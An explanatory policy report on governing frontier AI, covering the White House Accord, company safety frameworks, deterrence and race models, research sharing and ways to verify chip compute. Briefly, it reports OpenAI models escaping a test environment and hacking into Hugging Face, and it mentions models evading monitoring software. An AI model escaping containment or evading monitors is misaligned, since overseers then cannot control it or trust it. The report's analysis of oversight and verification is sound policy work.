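The Trump administration accepts government power over AI but refuses to share it with other governments. Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, and in June his government used export controls against Anthropic. He told the Assembly that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

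The American lead is a better argument against pausing alone than against a common rule, which would delay American and Chinese developers equally. This reply depends on good inspections, since China might secretly skip the tests. The growth argument is strongest against a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. A testing rule for a handful of companies would cost the economy far less.

As for sovereignty, a treaty would bind the United States only if the country chose to ratify it. Under jurisdictional certification, American officials would still examine American companies.

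Trump was least convincing when he compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about climate change, which he falsely calls a hoax. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have given some of the same warnings about AI, though they have commercial reasons to play down the danger.

### The White House Accord

A week after the speech, the administration presented its own alternative. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee of each board review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the promises "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce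 them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold the board committee's first review. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models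 had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point to its speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, and no international body has moved that fast. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways.

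The companies will hire their own auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that no one knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. An auditor writing for Federal News Network, in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), wants rules for auditors too, so that careless audit firms cannot undercut careful ones. The writer sells audits, but the worry is reasonable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad investments whose issuers were paying them.

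The Accord also does little for other countries. All six signatories are American, and the published deadlines include no commitment to share any of the auditors' findings with foreign governments.

### Rules written by the companies

There is a good practical argument for company-led rules. The developers own the computers needed to test frontier models and employ most of the people who understand the models, and only a few firms have to agree. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and within three days Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the call. By comparison, medicines regulators took seven years to agree on a template for clinical-trial plans.

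OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body by 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, should test the most powerful models before release. The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business.

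FINRA is only a limited argument for leaving companies alone, because it relies on the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Without such a law, an AI body could do no more than expel a company that broke its rules, and the company could keep selling its models. American antitrust law also generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, so companies that jointly slowed their development might need the government's permission.

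On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold in a series, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model.

To judge when a model is near a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

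perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the item that actually came next. A model that always gives the right item a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity threshold would not become obsolete just because developers found a cheaper way to train. But scores are comparable only on the same text, and later training can make a model much better at using tools or planning without lowering its perplexity at all.

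Common thresholds would ease the racing problem, but the proposal lacks the details needed to enforce them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. It is also unclear who would review the evidence or order a pause. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh for a first draft, but the proposal cannot restrain labs until its thresholds are specified.

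The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are even vaguer. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) traces them to a September meeting that King Charles held with AI companies in Scotland and the confidential talks that followed. Their backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control, but they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

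The companies' leaders do not claim they can manage alone. Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the risks were "bigger than any one company", and Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for international standards under American leadership. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since calling for a slower pace.

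### What became of the Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the best test of how companies respond to voluntary rules. The sixteen signatories each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining what levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. Four more companies joined later.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, though these were among the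 main things they had promised at Seoul.

These scores measure the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines conduct under an earlier set of promises, from 2023. It scores sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model files from theft was 17%. Companies may do more about security than they disclose, but outsiders cannot give them credit for it.

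Some individual cases are also discouraging. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was candid about the pressure to race, but a provision like this lets the least careful company weaken everyone else's promises.

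The commitments did achieve something. Only a few developers had a framework before Seoul, and California and the EU have since built on the practice in their own rules. Companies quickly agreed to publish a framework, but they took much longer to say in it when they would stop.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

Another school of thought expects threats of sabotage, rather than companies or treaties, to restrain the great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the United States and China will restrain each other in this way. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

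Hendrycks and colleagues start from what a government would fear if its rival were about to build superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, and either would be a disaster. The government would therefore try to stop the project. It could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Each side knows this, so neither makes an open bid for dominance. This deterrence needs no inspector or treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it already exists between the leading powers.

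*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison between nuclear deterrence and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to destroy its attacker even after being attacked, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government may therefore act too late if it waits until it is certain, but acting on a suspicion may start a war over an ordinary data centre.

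The strategy also requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that they can, since chips and buildings reveal little about a breakthrough in methods. This doubt has grown as AI systems have taken over more of the research, because the decisive work could happen inside a data centre that looks the same as it did a month earlier. Defenders reply that deterrence does not need perfect information, since a government that only suspects its rival is watching may hesitate, and that spies have often penetrated technology companies.

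That reply has some force, but threats work best when both sides know what will trigger them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want rival powers to distinguish threatening projects from acceptable ones, and suggest that AI tools might one day help with inspections. The two governments would then agree on a limit and check each other's compliance, which is much of what a coalition would do. Nuclear deterrence also coexisted with hotlines, treaties and inspections for decades. And the threat of sabotage would not prevent an accident with a model that neither side considered threatening.

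### A regulator with too much power

Some critics fear controls on AI more than the risks those controls are meant to reduce. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations that kept full access. An international body makes this worry worse, because people who dislike their own country's regulator can vote out the government or move abroad, but they would have less recourse against a body that covers many countries.

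Some of the proposals already described give good grounds for this fear. Jurisdictional certification would license civilian AI but exempt armed forces, so governments could end up with stronger models than anyone they govern. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto over the rules for everybody. It would also ban some kinds of research, which would require monitoring researchers, for decades if necessary. A joint laboratory with a monopoly would hold both the technology and the power to forbid it.

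Supporters reply that AI is already concentrated in a few companies, which answer mainly to their owners. A body that can only test models, or refuse to certify a regulator, cannot use those models to dominate anyone. Its founders could limit it further by separating the people who write the rules from those who judge violations, allowing appeals to a court, and making its powers expire unless members renew them. This is a good answer for a network like NAAIMES or an auditor like ICAO, but it is much less reassuring for a permanent ban on research, because a body able to enforce one would need wide surveillance powers however carefully its founders wrote the charter.

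Smaller developers have a more commercial complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Eight weeks later Cohere signed the Paris Declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was evidently willing to accept common commitments when governments took part. A coalition could address the complaint by exempting models below a compute threshold and letting only regulators vote on the final rules, as in ICH. The complaint is stronger against a standards body that the three largest developers design themselves.

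Regulators can also keep useful things from people. Congress tightened the American rules on new drugs in 1962, and in 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many medicines had since reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States. Patients who die waiting for a drug rarely make the news, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Yet Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA official had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

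An AI regulator would face the same temptation to delay models that could help find medicines or repair insecure software. Fixed deadlines would help. If testers had, say, 30 days to object before a company could release a model, they would have to justify any further delay. But the deadline would be safe only if testers could find the dangers within 30 days.

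## Does sharing research make AI safer?

The research a coalition shares can be anything from an accident report to a complete frontier model. Sharing it can help everyone avoid the same mistake but, depending on what is shared, can also help a rival or a criminal catch up. Sharing research therefore may not be the easiest of a coalition's three jobs, even though it doesn't require any government to admit inspectors or obey a foreign rule.

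### What members could share

The table is ordered roughly from the safest material to the most dangerous. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

| Material | Who gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Developers that might make the same mistake; governments that need early warning | A report may explain an attack well enough for others to copy it |
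| Evaluation methods | Countries that cannot design their own tests; developers that would otherwise face many different ones | Developers can train models to pass tests they know; tests for weapons knowledge may contain some of it |
| Safety techniques | All developers and their users | Some techniques also make models more capable; developers may respond by taking more risk |
| Capability research | Developers behind the leaders; members without frontier companies | More competitors reach the frontier, and the leaders have less time to spend on safety |
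| Model weights | Researchers, small companies and governments that fear losing access | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |

Incident reports offer the best trade-off between improving safety and protecting a developer's lead. A developer gives away little of that lead by describing how a model evaded its monitoring software, and airlines have long shared lessons from their own incidents without assigning blame. Evaluation methods are nearly as safe to share, and NAAIMES members already share them in joint tests, but the members need to keep some test questions secret.

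Safety techniques are hard to separate from capability research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also helped companies turn text predictors into chatbots they could sell. If a coalition promised to share only safety research, its members would have to argue about whether many such techniques counted.

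Some developers already publish their models' weights. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), estimates that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. It describes them as useful for research and customisation, but notes that their safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

### A race between two teams

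Rivals can also learn from shared research how close they are to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show that this knowledge can be dangerous.

In the two-team version, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

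A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which is then the most it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Cutting corners therefore does not pay as long as

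s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or at 1 if its lead is at least e. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times out of five. With a lead of 1, it chooses complete safety.

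If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses safety c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams expect to win anyway and are careful, while weak ones gamble. If the teams do not even know their own capabilities, both choose μ/(2e), again up to 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
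|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger is clearest in the third row. When teams keep their capabilities private, the risk is serious only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. When they know each other's capabilities, the risk is serious whenever those capabilities are close. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. In the last row, where enmity is lower and the range is narrow, knowing more about the rival reduces the risk.

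These results depend on the strong assumptions that the higher score always wins, precautions always slow a team down, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams cannot make an agreement. A coalition exists to change the last of these. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries or merging projects could reduce enmity, and less enmity always lowers the risk in their model. They also warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Their result is a reason for rivals not to reveal how close they are while they are still racing, but it has much less bearing on whether they should share a safety technique.

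Developers already advertise how well their released models perform, so a coalition would mostly add information about unreleased ones. It could limit the danger of sharing this information by showing it only to the officials who check compliance with the rules, not to competing developers.

### When luck decides the winner

The assumption that the higher score always wins matters a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a chance of winning that depends on the gap between the two scores, k₁ and k₂:

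P(team 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so even close rivals have reason to be careful. A team that knows it is far behind may also stop competing, while one that only fears it is behind may take risks. Openness about capabilities is therefore more dangerous than secrecy only when leads are decisive. In one simulation of bitter rivals, the two were equally dangerous at an m of about 6.

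Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing how many they had. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of that rush. But disclosure sped up the race in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik publicly showed a narrow Soviet lead and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases show how the model could apply, but Emery-Xu and colleagues did not use them to test it against other explanations.

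Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Frontier AI now looks closer to the first case because developers can partly predict the gains from more compute, although a new method could still let a weaker team win.

In their model, the loser can also cause an accident. The more the loser's precautions matter, the less both sides invest in safety, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. This version probably fits AI better than a race in which only the winner can do harm, since a company in second place also trains and releases AI systems.

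### When better safety leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines whether states take more risks when technology becomes safer, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this response risk compensation.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but also a greater chance of a disaster that hurts both states.

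In one example with low enmity, the states hold back from the most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If a new technique cuts that chance to 16%, both states deploy the powerful version at every stage of the race. The race as a whole is then more likely to end in disaster, even though each use is safer. A much bigger improvement would make the race safer, because the lower risk of each use would outweigh the more frequent use.

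Bitter enemies are more likely than mild rivals to benefit from a shared safety technique, because bitter enemies may already be using the most dangerous version of an AI system. If so, the technique makes that version safer without leading anyone to switch to it.

The result holds only if states would otherwise hold back and the improvement is fairly small. The model also assumes that each state can see how much the other knows, and that both settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a technique until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions safer. They do not oppose sharing safety research in general.

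AI developers have made similar choices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies then released the models. Better safeguards may have made them more willing to do so, but this does not show that the total risk rose.

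Waiting to share also leaves other developers without a technique they could be using. A coalition could instead share techniques and set a common standard for release, so that a developer could not use every gain in safety to justify releasing something more dangerous.

### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader could also share some discoveries if the laggard agrees to give up the most dangerous line of work. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this kind of deal in *The IAEA Solution*.

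In the model, money would not work as well as shared knowledge. A laggard could take a single large payment and carry on racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to be caught, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

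When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the leader's advantage over the laggard is moderate. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead does not need a deal. The basic model assumes that each side can see what the other does, but Stafford and Trager find that some deals still work when monitoring is imperfect.

Stafford and Trager take the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and they think the offer of civilian technology is part of why most have not. Such a deal is credible because the lagging country can still build what it promised to give up, but that ability is also the deal's main danger.

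### Whether civilian nuclear help spread weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested this danger using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Using statistical tests and case studies, Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

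In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied nuclear assistance from the IAEA rather than from individual countries. They compared states' use of the agency's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of such assistance, with their pursuit of nuclear weapons. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This finding is uncomfortable for the treaty's supporters because the IAEA also runs the inspections.

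Neither study can fully rule out the reverse explanation, that governments already interested in a bomb ask for more civilian help. Few countries have ever tried to build one, so a handful of cases can strongly affect the statistics. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses to Fuhrmann. In his own research, Kroenig emphasises sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb designs or enrichment plants, over ordinary civilian cooperation.

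Other critics think civilian nuclear help can make a country less likely to build a bomb. Hymans (2011) argues that cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons, for example because scientists with foreign training and contacts may emigrate. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that energy programmes improve technical skills, but argues that they also attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

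The evidence shows that peaceful nuclear assistance can backfire, but not that it usually does. For AI, this supports treating capability research much more cautiously than incident reports. A country with a civilian reactor also still has a lot of work to do before it can build a bomb, whereas an attacker can use a model that finds software weaknesses the same day a defender can.

Narrower nuclear cooperation carried less of this risk. American laboratories worked with Chinese laboratories from 1994 to 1999, and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005, to exchange methods for preventing accidents and theft. But the exchange with China ended amid American accusations of nuclear espionage.

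### What rivals already share on AI

Chinese and American researchers have twice helped write a common list of safety problems to work on. The first, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), drew on an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who contributed as individuals. The list covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them after release.

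The 2026 edition, published in July, has contributors from 13 countries, including some at Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It adds a companion report on managing AI agents and a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. It also calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

Song and colleagues compare this cooperation to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The comparison works best for research that gives nobody much of an advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols the most promising. Song and colleagues, who draw on Bucknall's work, also list risk-management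 standards and risk evaluations.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, so contributors can agree on it without sharing unpublished results. The *International AI Safety Report* also relies mainly on existing research. It lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, although American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed drafts.

Allies have gone further and funded research together. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power for work on keeping advanced AI under human control. No Chinese institution was among the launch partners. Joint funding is easier to arrange than an exchange of secrets because researchers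 can publish their findings and no company has to share confidential information.

Sharing research makes AI safer only if developers use it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Those incentives have to come from laws, customers or a coalition's rules, because sharing research can supply only the methods.

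### Export controls on knowledge

Governments also limit what their researchers may share. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict running certain models abroad but would still allow foreigners to use them through a website or app. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

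The draft exempts technology already public through research papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). American export rules also generally exempt published research.

These exemptions protect the Singapore Consensus and ordinary academic work, but coalition members would most want to exchange material that is unsafe to publish, such as the details of a biological-weapons test or an unpatched flaw in a model's safeguards. If the material counts as controlled technology, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to show it confidentially to a foreign AI security institute, but not to discuss it once it is public. The two governments could fix this by agreeing in advance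 on a licence for incident reports and evaluation methods, limited to named institutes and excluding weights and training methods.

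## Can compliance be checked?

A coalition cannot enforce a rule unless it can find out who is breaking it. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where AI chips are and what they are computing. For a testing rule, they need to know what a model can do and whether customers get the version that passed. If the coalition bans some kinds of research, inspectors need to know what people are working on in secret.

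The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), divides verification methods into four groups: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that reports on its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers. The board thinks outsiders could check some things now or soon, including the amount of compute, the location of chips and whether a developer follows its safety procedures. The board does not think outsiders can reliably check a model's inner workings.

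According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that declared chips are doing what their owners say and that nobody is using undeclared ones. Anyone who wants to cheat will try to evade the weaker check. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually cover both tasks by itself, but that states could get around the first three, which are technical, today.

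| Claim to check | Usable now | Prototype or early research | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Custody records, site visits, video inspections | Timed signals from chips | Location hardware that resists tampering by a state |
| What they compute | Cloud billing records, power meters | Traffic recorders, re-running parts of a training run | Secure meters inside chips |
| What a model can do | Tests by AI security institutes | Tests that hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester | Reliable inspection of a model's inner workings |
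| How it is deployed | Audits, tests of public products | Re-running a sample of users' requests | Hardware that proves which model is running |
| Whether secret research is under way | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | – | – |

### Locating listed chips

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. Auditors can pick chips at random and follow them through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. It rates these paper trails as the least effective way to locate chips, because sellers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies.

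Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits highly, but a smuggler can fool an inspector who only counts servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle AI hardware to China (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff credentials, look for tampered labels and test that the equipment works.

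Inspectors could also ask for a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the chip is secretly in another country, it will probably arrive late or not at all. The disruption would be small, since one American computing centre already replaces about 0.45% of its chips each year because of faults. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce export controls.

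A third method estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. A cheat could take over a server, or use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is. The method also cannot track chips in transit, because chips can reply only once they are installed and connected.

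Engineers have tried a basic version of location checking on Nvidia's H100, but the industry disagrees publicly about whether it is ready. The Chip Security Act, a bill still before the US Congress in November 2026, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but in December 2025 it announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology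 Review Reports*, 2026).

### What 300 random checks can find

Inspectors do not need to check every listed chip. If a fraction f of them has gone missing and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are missing, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table applies the formula to a registry of one million chips.

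| Missing chips | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 on the list | 95% | 300 |
| 1,000 on the list | 26% | 3,000 |
| 100 on the list | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 never listed | 0% | No number is enough |

The formula assumes that owners cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose and that inspectors always recognise a fake. If inspectors recognised only half the fakes they examined, the chance in the first row would fall from 95% to 78%.

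The problem in the last row is more serious. Iraq hid its nuclear programme from inspectors in the same way, by leaving it out of the declarations they were checking.

### Finding chips that nobody listed

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden chips the weakest point in any agreement that relies on controlling hardware. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

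Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual on a building of that size. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows what hidden clusters could do at the rate used earlier for the draft agreement's limits.

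| Hidden H100s | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours | 23 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 8 months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | More than 6 years |

A cluster that satellites would probably miss could exceed the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in less than two weeks. Disguising the site could hide a larger cluster, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

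Small data centres will also become more useful for breaking the rules. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls by a factor of three a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a 10-megawatt site becomes almost five times as useful every year. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to track chips rather than look for data centres.

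A developer can also spread training over many sites, each too small to attract attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than frontier models, so for now the method threatens low compute limits more than high ones.

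Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing. This is much easier than finding old chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the new ones. Inspectors would then mainly have to find chips that owners hid before the agreement began.

### Checking what chips compute

Cloud companies already record who uses their chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which the software was 95% accurate, but the users were not trying to disguise their work.

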